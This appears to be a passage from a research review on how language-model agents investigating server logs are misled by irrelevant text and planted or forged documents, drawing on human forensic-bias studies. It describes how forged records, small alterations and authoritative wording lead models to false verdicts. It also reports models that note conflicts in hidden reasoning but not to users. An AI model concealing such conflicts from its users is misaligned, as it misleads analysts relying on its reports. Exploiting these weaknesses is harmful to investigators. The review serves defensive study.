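Forensic laboratories can limit what an examiner knows. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) describes a system in which a case manager knows the whole case but gives each examiner only the information they need until they have reached a conclusion. A second examiner can also repeat the examination without knowing the first result, and an examiner can compare a print with samples from several people, not just the suspect.

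Examiners need some context, so *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) proposes revealing it in stages, on the grounds that the order of information can change a decision. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), an expert starts with the evidence itself, then receives other relevant information, beginning with the least biasing and most objective. For example, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document and forms an opinion of its letter shapes before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

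*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) gives a formal test of which context an examiner needs. Context is relevant if it changes the probability of seeing the evidence, given either that two prints come from the same source or that they do not. Knowing that a fingerprint came from a curved surface is relevant because the curve distorts the print. A confession is irrelevant to the comparison because it makes guilt more likely without changing how the prints would look. If the examiner lets the confession strengthen the match, a court that hears of the confession separately would count it twice.

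*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes Bill Thompson's model of how forensic decisions affect verdicts. In the model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. The model does not measure how often this happens, but it is a reason to doubt that more information always helps, although some practitioners argue that context makes decisions more accurate.

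Planted evidence makes the choice harder. In the earlier example, investigators became more likely to find a maintenance record after an intrusion once intruders had learned to forge one. Whether the suspect could write to the maintenance log is therefore relevant under the formal test, and an examiner who does not know that the suspect had this access will trust the record too much. A colleague's belief that the suspect is innocent is irrelevant. Relevant and irrelevant information can be hard to separate. For example, a detective's remark that the suspect was a skilled administrator contains both a fact about access and a hint of guilt.

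Revealing context in stages also depends on the raw evidence being more trustworthy than the context. An examiner who starts with a forged log forms a first opinion from the forgery. Examiners could instead start with the records that the suspect was least able to change, though these studies did not test this. The same procedure is easy to try on a model, because the operator controls what enters its input and when.

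### Measures to use on models

The experiments with people counted things that researchers can also count for a language model.

| Measure | Result for people | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | None of 53 examiners reported all 11 traces; about two thirds reported five to eight | Share of known traces in the model's report |
| Verdicts | Five professional teams caught 82% of forged memory images and recognised 91% of genuine ones | The same two rates on a mix of forged and genuine cases |
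| Changed verdicts | Fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing of a confession or an alibi | Share of verdicts that change when only the background story changes |
| Agreement | At best 0.51 among examiners with the same file and story | The same score across different models |
| Time | On average 375 minutes to expose a forged memory image and 426 to clear a genuine one; 680 and 386 for disks | Number of queries and length of the written reasoning |

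Each verdict needs both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. A model that called every record forged would catch every forgery but be useless, as would one that reported every event in a log as a finding. Time is the least reliable measure, since even among people, forged images took longer than genuine ones for one of disk and memory, and the order reversed for the other.

Agreement between runs of one model needs careful interpretation, because repeated runs resemble asking one examiner the same question many times, while Sunde and Dror compared different examiners. Researchers can give one model the same disk with each of the four stories, using a fresh session each time so that it has no memory of the others, whereas Sunde and Dror had to use different people for each story. A model can also give different answers to the same question, so researchers should rerun each case with the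 story unchanged to measure how often its answers vary. Only changes beyond that rate would be an effect of the story.

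## Irrelevant details in word problems, and whether longer reasoning filters them out

Forensic examiners can change their judgment after hearing something irrelevant about a case. The simplest way to test a language model for a similar weakness is to add one true but irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem. The right answer is certain and stays the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the extra sentence.

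### One extra sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a test called GSM-IC from 100 problems in GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems. They chose easy problems that a model had already solved with at least one prompting method. They wrote variants of each problem by adding one irrelevant sentence. The sentence was either on or off the problem's topic, named either a stranger or a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and contained a number either similar in size to those in the problem or very different. This gave 58,052 variants, of which they used 4,000.

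The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, under three ways of asking. The last two columns show results with two attempted remedies. One was a line telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, and the other was taking the most common of 20 answers.

| Way of asking | Original problems | With the extra sentence | Instruction to ignore irrelevant information | Most common of 20 answers |
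|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| Split into smaller questions first | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 93.4 |
| Write a short program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.6 |

The extra sentence lowered accuracy most when it was on the same topic as the problem. With step-by-step solutions, the model got 63.1% right when the sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. The size of the number in the extra sentence mattered less.

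Shi and colleagues also counted the problems for which the model solved every variant they tried, about 40 per problem. Reasoning step by step, the model did so for only 6 of the 100 problems, and the best combination of methods reached 45. The measure is strict, since a model that erred at random 5% of the time would solve all 40 variants for only about 13% of problems. It is more relevant than average accuracy if an adversary can choose the irrelevant sentence, because the adversary needs only one that works, but less relevant if the irrelevant material is there by accident.

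### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the extra statement harder to dismiss. Their GSM-NoOp problems include a clause that seems to require a calculation but doesn't. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has.

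The correct working is 2 × 44 = 88 for Sunday, then 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the tested models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, wrongly subtracted the five small kiwis, which still count toward the total. They got 88 − 5 = 83 for Sunday and 44 + 58 + 83 = 185 in total.

| Model | Correct without the clause | Correct with it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
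| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Some of the clauses they added support this conclusion less well than the one about kiwis. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a person might reasonably wonder why the question mentions it.

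*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) disputes another claim by Mirzadeh and colleagues, that accuracy falls when only the names and numbers in a problem change. The re-evaluation found a statistically significant effect for only 8 of 20 models, and in several cases larger numbers in the new problems explained some or all of it. This criticism concerns the main set of rewritten problems. GPT-4o did almost equally well on the originals and the rewritten versions (95.0% and 94.9%), so its loss of almost 32 points on GSM-NoOp needs another explanation.

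### How newer models do

The models in both tables are now several generations old. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reported in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that by mid-2025, reasoning models kept high accuracy on GSM-IC even when they reasoned at length. Clauses like those in GSM-NoOp still caused errors in 2026. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of the test with clauses proposed by Claude Opus 4.7. Models lost roughly 10 percentage points on it, whether or not they wrote out their working. The loss is smaller than in 2024, but the models and clauses are different, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

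Logic puzzles allow a harsher test because researchers can add any number of irrelevant rules. *QMFOL* (2026) compared puzzles with no irrelevant rules to puzzles with up to 20. Accuracy generally fell, but less for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 than for most other models. The older open model Qwen3-32B lost 26.4 percentage points. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), several open models still solved every puzzle when 128 irrelevant rules were added to a four-step deduction, but the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, fell to 65% with 64 rules.

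Simple irrelevant details are therefore a much smaller problem for good recent models than they were for models in 2023. Irrelevant material is still harder to handle when the model reasons for a long time or when it comes from documents and tools.

### Accuracy as the reasoning gets longer

Gema and colleagues tested whether models do better on problems with distractors when they reason for longer. They used trivial questions, such as a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer was always two. The distractors were either statements full of numbers, such as probabilities, or fragments of program code, with 2,500 questions of each type.

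They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for more or less reasoning, usually by specifying a number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In the natural setup, they asked each question five times without mentioning length and compared the shortest answers with the longest.

| Model | Distractors with numbers | Distractors with code |
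|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% in both setups | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% in the controlled setup, less in the natural one |
| OpenAI o3 | Stable in the controlled setup, slight decline in the natural one | Rose with longer reasoning in the controlled setup, mixed in the natural one |
| DeepSeek R1 | Flat in the controlled setup; fell from 70% to 30% in the natural one with five distractors | No clear change |

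The natural setup is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes, because a model confused by a distractor will write more, and the length may be a result of the confusion. The controlled setup largely avoids this problem because the researchers chose how much reasoning to request. DeepSeek R1's large decline appeared only in the natural setup, whereas Claude Opus 4's appeared in both, so the evidence that longer reasoning itself was harmful is much stronger for Claude Opus 4.

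The o3 model had a different weakness. When Gema and colleagues worded a trivial question like a famous probability puzzle, it tried to solve the puzzle instead. Adding distractors in the controlled setup improved its accuracy, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

Another of their tasks, predicting a student's grade from details of the student's life, is closer to an investigation because the model has to decide which facts matter. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. Including 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades in the prompt mostly prevented this. An investigator might benefit in the same way from seeing past alerts with known outcomes, though the experiment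 didn't test that.

### Noise in documents and tool output

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to 11 existing tests covering document search, reasoning, biased or unsafe answers, and simulated customer service with tools. They ran each test without distractors and with each of three kinds: a random document, a random chat between a user and a chatbot, and a "hard negative", which another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They removed distractors that gave useful information. The scores below are averages over the 11 tests.

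| Reasoning model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The small model in the last row has the largest relative loss, about 80%. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, an average that a single very low score pulls down sharply. Much of the small model's drop comes from one customer-service test, where its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, its loss is about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 29% instead of 38%. These losses are still large, but all the models date from 2025.

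The effect of the look-alike text varied by task and model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test that requires combining several documents. On that test, gpt-oss-120b lost less than five points. In the retail customer-service test, all three large models' scores fell from between 64 and 75 to about 25. An investigating agent's work is more like searching documents and using tools than like competition mathematics.

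Lee and colleagues also turned the reasoning models into agents with tools such as a document search and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models when there were no distractors, but worse with any of the three kinds. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents did worse with distractors because they treat what their tools return as reliable. An agent then carries a wrong guess from one step into the next as if it were established, and runs further searches based on it, which bring in more irrelevant text.

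### Why irrelevant text has an effect

Mirzadeh and colleagues trace the mistakes to training data. Ordinary school problems need almost every number they include, so a model that has seen thousands of them may learn to use every number it finds. They noticed that models often treated the word "discount" as a signal to multiply, whatever the context. The 2026 rebuild of GSM-NoOp partly supports this explanation. Neutral filler containing the same number as the misleading clause reduced accuracy by about 5 to 7 points, while filler without digits had no measurable effect. The number alone therefore caused part of the drop in accuracy, and the suggestive wording caused the rest.

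If irrelevant details mislead models because their training problems had none, training on problems that include such details should help. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that it did, including on problems unlike those in the training set.

Models are also distracted more by text that resembles the question. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each part of its input when it produces a word. Lee and colleagues measured attention in a small Qwen model on the counting questions of Gema and colleagues, and found that the model gave the distractors much more weight when it answered wrongly. This doesn't show that the extra attention caused the errors, since a model that has already started to use a distractor will also attend to it. Lee and colleagues also found that the more a distractor resembled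 the question, the lower the accuracy and the longer the reasoning, but longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to check whether similar-looking text was useful.

Long reasoning gives the model more chances to return to the distractor. In the reasoning Gema and colleagues examined, models often started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then went back to the details and got the question wrong. The models also tried to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible on most hard problems. Models that read pictures as well as text show a similar pattern. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that reasoning versions generally mentioned distractors more often than the base models did, and that wrong answers contained many more of these mentions than right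 ones. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), irrelevant text in the question reduced accuracy by making the reasoning longer, while irrelevant objects in the picture reduced accuracy without adding much length.

A model can get these problems wrong without using the irrelevant detail directly. In one GSM-IC problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, so she needs six bars a year and spends $48. The irrelevant detail is that a neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With one prompt, Codex used the 10 and answered $960. With another, it didn't use the 10 but left out the fact that each bar lasts two months, and answered $96. A reviewer who only looked for the irrelevant number in the working would miss the second error.

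### Where reasoning and instructions helped

Reasoning has also made models more robust. On GSM-NoOp, o1-preview lost about half as many points as GPT-4o. *DAGGER* (2026), which studied word problems with distractors as part of work on languages with little training text, found that reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones. They still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, and wrote about five times as much per problem. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, some reasoning models and some ordinary ones had perfect scores with 128 irrelevant rules, so the type of model did not predict the result. Gema and colleagues also found that the effect of longer reasoning depended on both the model and the task. Customers will therefore have to test whether a higher reasoning setting helps on their own logs.

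The evidence on prompts is also mixed. The extra sentence had lowered scores by 22.6 points, and Shi and colleagues' instruction to ignore irrelevant information recovered 5.4 of them. Showing the model one worked example with a distractor helped about as much. On GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same question, without the misleading clause, into the prompt. Several models did no better, but some that were weaker on the ordinary problems did much better. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt designed for finding information in a large set of documents, but it changed two Qwen models' scores on tests with look-alike text by less than a point. Rewarding the models during training for pointing to the useful passage worked better, raising the smaller model's score from 24.6 to 33.4 but the larger one's only from 41.6 to 44.4.

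An instruction can also make a model refuse to answer. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models true statements about the wrong year, place or person, such as a minimum wage for 2016 when the question asked about 2015. Telling the models to use only applicable information, and otherwise to say that there wasn't enough, roughly halved the answers taken from these statements, mainly because the models declined to answer much more often. They also became less accurate when the right information was present. The models ran without extended reasoning.

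Irrelevant text sometimes improves an answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was given an incomplete sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, and it gave high scores to "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian being the main language in Russia came first, the model preferred "Spanish". The added sentence had no information about Argentina, but it made clear what kind of answer was wanted. Removing everything that doesn't bear directly on a question can therefore remove useful context too.

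### What this means for reading logs

Most lines in a log have nothing to do with the break-in under investigation, but many look relevant because they contain the same usernames, machines and programs as the important lines. According to the results above, such lines are more harmful than random text. An intruder who wants to delay an investigation may not need to forge anything, because a lot of ordinary activity has the same effect as ambiguity-increasing deception. Checking whether each line is true would not help, since every line would be true.

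Wang and colleagues found that a true statement about the wrong case made models switch to the wrong answer on 29.3% of the questions they had answered correctly without any context. This fell to 0.9% when the right statement was there too. A log entry for the right user on the wrong day may mislead an agent in the same way if its search missed the right entry. Asking the agent whether the entry applies is only a partial check. The models recognised the mismatch in 62.4% of cases, and still gave the wrong answer in about a fifth of those.

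Small losses in accuracy also add up over an investigation. Suppose, for illustration, that noise causes an error in 2% of an agent's steps and that each investigation takes 20 steps. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, about a third of its investigations will contain at least one. A good agent would catch some of its errors, but Lee and colleagues' results with agents suggest that early mistakes can also make later ones more likely.

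Filtering the logs first carries a risk that doesn't arise in the word problems. Whoever writes a word problem knows which sentence is irrelevant, but in an investigation the agent has to work this out. If told to ignore irrelevant lines, it could drop the one faint trace of the intruder. Summaries carry the same risk. Lee and colleagues tested three methods in which a model reorganises its own context, and found that they removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task required. In the workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues, the model call that gives the verdict receives only a summary of this kind.

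Noise is easier to handle than a convincing forgery because it makes models less certain. When Lee and colleagues gave models up to ten look-alike texts per question, their answers became steadily less certain. A rule that passes uncertain cases to a person would therefore catch some of the errors that noise causes.

Experiments on planted evidence need to control for distraction. If an agent does worse after researchers add a forged maintenance record to its logs, the false claim may have misled it, or the extra relevant-looking record may only have distracted it. The 2026 rebuild of GSM-NoOp separated these effects by comparing each misleading clause with neutral filler of the same length containing the same number. The equivalent for logs would be a genuine maintenance record of similar length for a different machine. Only the difference between the agent's results with the forged record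 and with the genuine one would measure how far it had believed the forgery.

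## Fabricated documents set against what a model already knows

A fabricated document makes a false claim about the subject of the question, unlike an irrelevant sentence in a word problem, which is usually true and only has to be ignored. Most experiments with fabricated documents use general knowledge, such as who directed a film, because models have often learned the right answer in training. The document then contradicts what the model knows, which is called a knowledge conflict. This is a favourable case for the model because it has something to check the document against.

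### How the tests work

Researchers first ask a model a set of questions without any documents and keep the ones it answers correctly. They then ask those questions again in fresh sessions, each time with a document that gives a false answer, and count how often the model switches to it:

share misled = questions now answered with the false answer / questions answered correctly without the document

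Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right on its own. With false documents added, it gives the document's answer to 360 of them, keeps its own answer to 150 and says it is unsure about 90. The share misled is 360/600, or 60%. Wang and colleagues use this measure in *MISLEADQA*. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, report the memorization ratio instead:

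memorization ratio = answers kept / (answers kept + answers switched)

This leaves out the 90 unsure answers, so the ratio is 150/510, or 29%, which makes it look as if the model followed the document 71% of the time. Figures from different studies can therefore differ by 10 points or more even when the models behaved identically.

A right answer also doesn't prove that the model knew it, especially in a multiple-choice test. Wang and colleagues asked each model 200 of their questions three times with the options in different orders, and only 62% of the initially right answers were right all three times. A false statement misled the models on 55% of these consistently right answers, compared with 71% of all initially right answers, a figure inflated by lucky guesses.

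### Word swaps and coherent documents

In early studies, researchers made false documents by replacing the right name in a true passage with another of the same type. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored such passages about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues suspected that inconsistencies in the passages revealed the substitution. In one of their examples, the altered text named London as the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

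They therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They first asked the model under test a question and had it write out the background to its answer, for instance that Demis Hassabis is the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. They then replaced the answer, here with Jeff Dean, and had ChatGPT invent a passage supporting the new one. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, they showed the model its own background text and dropped any question on which its answer changed, since the original answer was probably not stable.

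When two invented passages were the only evidence, the models usually gave up their own answers. On questions about people, places and works, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2, the highest of the eight models. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases where a model kept its answer. Most involved common sense that was hard to override or a passage that didn't directly contradict the answer.

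Two features of the experiment make these figures look worse than they are. The models were instructed to answer from the evidence, so some of the switching was compliance. The researchers also kept questions that a model had answered wrongly, reasoning that these answers, too, are stored in the model. ChatGPT's unaided answers were wrong about as often as they were right, so many of the "false" passages may have corrected it. The experiment therefore measures how readily models accept evidence that contradicts their answers, whether or not that evidence is false.

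### Why coherence persuades

When only the name in a passage is swapped, the other details still fit the old answer. Under the odds rule, a mention of the Washington Monument is evidence for Washington, so a reader who weighs the whole passage may reasonably decide that the name is a mistake. Xie and colleagues found that larger models resisted swapped names more than smaller models of the same family, perhaps because they were better at noticing the mismatch. An invented passage has no details left over from the old answer, and it adds support for the new one. For example, one passage claimed that a town called Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited a government website and a royal palace there. The invented passages may have worked because they contradicted themselves less or because they offered more apparent evidence, and the experiment did not separate these two explanations.

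Later results suggest that a model can accept a false claim without supporting evidence if nothing in the text contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, placed a single invented sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. The sentence gave no evidence for its claim and no details that could contradict it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates include questions that the models could not have answered unaided, but four of the five models still followed the sentence at least 94% of the time when the subject was among the best-known third. The prompt contained only the sentence and the question, however, so a model could reasonably have taken the question to be about the sentence.

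Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, looked inside small open models for the cause. When a coherent false paragraph preceded a question about a capital city, Gemma 2B gave the right answer a probability of only 3%. Switching off the most influential attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another, raised the probability to 12%. Switching off three heads raised it to 24%, but switching off ten raised it only to 14%. Of the four heads that mattered most with swapped names, two had the opposite effect with coherent paragraphs. Apparently, no fixed part of the model served as its memory, so a defender could not simply strengthen that part.

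### ClashEval: how the size of the error matters

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong the document was. They collected almost 1,300 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a genuine excerpt containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the excerpt, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names slightly, substantially or absurdly (Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface). The table covers the cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong.

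| Model | Gave the document's false answer | Kept its own right answer | Gave some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |

Wu and colleagues summarise this as models overriding their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time", but that is true of only two of the six models. They also report a "context bias" for each model (30.4% for GPT-4o), which is exactly half the figure in the second column. This appears to be the same errors as a share of a set of documents, half of which were correct.

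The further the altered value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. This is sensible behaviour, but it means a forger is more likely to mislead a model with a small change, such as moving a time by an hour. Adoption also fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject, for each 10-point rise in the probability the model gave its own answer.

Wu and colleagues used the second pattern to decide when a model should trust its memory. The model answers once with the document and once without. The system ranks each answer's probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, then keeps the answer with the higher rank. For GPT-4o, this cut errors caused by following a false document from 30.4% to 10.7% of all cases and raised overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but errors caused by ignoring a correct document rose from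 2.1% to 8.5%.

*PoisonedRAG* and other papers study how a forger who cannot give a model a document directly can instead plant false passages in the collection it searches.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The largest collection of false documents is MisBench, introduced by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* It has more than 10 million passages, written by Llama 3 70B, for 431,113 questions. The researchers asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several sizes of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, to judge or use these passages. On questions a model had answered correctly by itself, one false passage about a single fact brought the memorization ratio below 20% for every model.

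Some models recognised the same kind of passage when asked directly whether it was misinformation. GPT-4o identified 91.4% of false claims about facts it knew, Qwen2.5 72B identified 57.2%, and Qwen2.5 7B identified 14.2%. These figures cover only false passages, so a model that called everything misinformation would score 100%. Guessing would score 50%, and the lowest scores fall below that, which suggests that those models mostly assumed passages were true.

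Wang and colleagues paired each of their true but inapplicable statements with a false one that supported the same wrong answer. They made the false statement by replacing only the answer in a correct sentence. The false statements misled the models on 75.4% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 29.3% for the true statements. Within the Qwen3 family, the share misled rose from 63.7% for the 8B model to 85.4% for the 32B model. The instruction to use only applicable information lowered the average only to 69.4%. However, it also told the models not to correct the text from outside knowledge, so models that accepted the false statement were following the instruction.

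The prompt's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. When Jeripity Venkata had the models commit to their own answers first and then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, about 14 points less than before. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71% across the five models. That instruction does not always work. The same paper cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from memory, but its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the contradicting text was highly plausible.

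In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), the most common failure was to follow the false document without noting any conflict with what the model knew, although GPT and Claude kept to their own knowledge more often than the other models. Models that pointed out the conflict in their answers were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two open models noted the conflict in their reasoning far more often than in the explanation they gave the user. An analyst who reads just an agent's final report would miss the conflicts noted only in its reasoning.

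### Style, source and stated confidence

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how the wording of a false statement affects whether a model accepts it. They worded a false version of each of 3,462 facts in 19 ways, giving 65,778 statements. After each statement, they asked the model one yes-or-no question about the true answer and one about the false answer, and counted it as persuaded only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. They tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and analysed 16, because two knew too few of the facts.

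| How the falsehood is expressed | Example | Effect compared with chance ranking |
|---|---|---|
| As if to a child | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" | More persuasive |
| As a command or reminder | "Remember that London is the capital of France" | More persuasive |
| In formal language | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London" | More persuasive |
| Citing an authority | The World Factbook as the source | More persuasive |
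| As a supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France" | More persuasive |
| With an emotional appeal | An angry demand to accept the truth | More persuasive |
| As someone's belief | "My brother believes..." | Less persuasive |
| With weak confidence | "might be" | Less persuasive |
| As a question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Less persuasive |
| As a consequence of a false condition | What would follow if Berlin were not Germany's capital | Less persuasive |

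Hedging a claim made it less persuasive, but stating it with strong confidence had no reliable effect across the models. Citing a recognised source made a claim more persuasive, while unattributed hearsay had no reliable effect. Some of the results may not be mistakes, since a model that answers "London" after the word "suppose" may be accepting the premise for the sake of argument. The ranking shows which wordings worked better, but not by how much.

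Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less often than smaller ones, while instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed them at a high rate at every size. Instruction tuning generally made models less susceptible, but Qwen3 8B followed the statements 18.1 points more often after it.

Peng and colleagues compared whole passages in six styles. Passages resembling encyclopedia entries or scientific references were the most misleading for questions about a single fact. News reports and confidently worded passages were more misleading for questions that required combining facts. The researchers rescaled the scores to make the differences between styles easier to see, so the size of those differences is uncertain.

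Log entries and maintenance records are normally formal and unhedged, and they often name a system or department as their source. Given these results, a forger who copies the genuine format also copies a persuasive style. Wording is also a poor basis for a defence, because genuine records are written the same way.

### Whether reasoning helps

Longer reasoning could give a model that knows the right answer a chance to recall it and compare it with a false document. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested six models on 200 questions, running two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking both on and off. The paper examines whether the reasoning a model shows the user changes when its verdict does. On one question, the false document said that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, was a politician. With thinking off, Claude accepted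 this under one prompt and rejected it under another. Both times it recalled that Seki was an astronomer who co-discovered a comet and played the guitar, and it rated its confidence at 4 out of 5.

Across all the models, pairs of explanations that reached opposite verdicts on a question had a similarity score of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same verdict and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions. Turning on thinking made little difference. Gemini's hidden reasoning varied more with the verdict than its visible explanation did, but Claude's did not. Only 71 pairs had opposite verdicts, with 3 to 13 per model, so the comparison between models is weak. Still, an analyst can't assume that an agent accepted a forged record for the reasons it gives.

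Thinking may help more when the model has other documents to compare. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking on questions with several documents. In 38.4% of the cases where thinking gave the better result, the non-thinking version had failed to compare conflicting documents, and in another 27.7% it had not picked out the most relevant document. The analysis leaves out cases where thinking did worse, so it doesn't measure how much thinking helps overall.

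These comparisons do not show how often reasoning before answering keeps a model from being misled by a single false document. Wang and colleagues list models that reason first among the cases still to be tested.

### Questions that memory cannot answer

All these tests rely on the model having learned something relevant. An investigator's main question is usually about a private event, such as who logged in to a particular server last night. No model has learned the answer, because the event happened after training and nobody published it, so the standard test would discard the question at the first step.

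A document is most useful when the model knows least, which is also when the model has the least protection against a false one. The news questions in *ClashEval* are a partial example. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of them correctly without the article and 97.1% with a correct one. The rule that Wu and colleagues proposed would help little here, because the model's own guess about last night's news would have a low probability and the system would almost always choose the document.

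A stricter rule, to prefer memory whenever it disagrees with the records, would fail differently. In the earlier example with night-time logins, the 20% prior probability that an alert is an intrusion came from general experience. An investigator who relied on that alone would assign 20% to every alert and learn nothing from the logs.

General knowledge can still expose an impossible claim. Kaspersky's researchers caught the forged header because they knew what code Visual Studio 2010 produces, and a model might know the same. But a maintenance job at 3 a.m. is possible, so even a model that knows a lot about servers has no reason to reject a record of one.

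Unfamiliar names may also make documents harder for models to reason about. *MemoReason* (2026) tests this by replacing the real people and places in documents with invented names. Accuracy fell for models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, even though the documents contained the information they needed. It was lowest when about half of the names were invented, which also introduced conflicts with what the models knew about the real ones. Internal machine names and usernames are similarly unfamiliar to models.

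A model that doesn't know the facts can still look for inconsistencies in the text. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's detection rate fell only from 91.4% to 88.2% when it didn't know the fact in question, but Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 57.2% to 43.8%. They improved detection by giving models an outside account to compare with the suspect passage. Their system looked up the subject on Wikipedia, had the model write its own description from that, and then asked it which of the two texts was more likely to be misinformation. This raised Llama 3 8B's detection rate for false claims about single facts from 18.2% to 70.7%, while adding the Wikipedia text to the prompt without the comparison raised it only to 23.2%. An agent investigating a company's server would need a different source for its outside account, such as the separate ticketing system in the earlier example, because Wikipedia doesn't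 cover the server.

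## Contradictions between documents

A model can't check a private login record against its memory, but its input may contain a second record of the same login. If an intruder forged one and couldn't reach the other, the two will disagree. The student forgers in the Freiling experiments usually gave themselves away by changing one record and leaving another that contradicted it.

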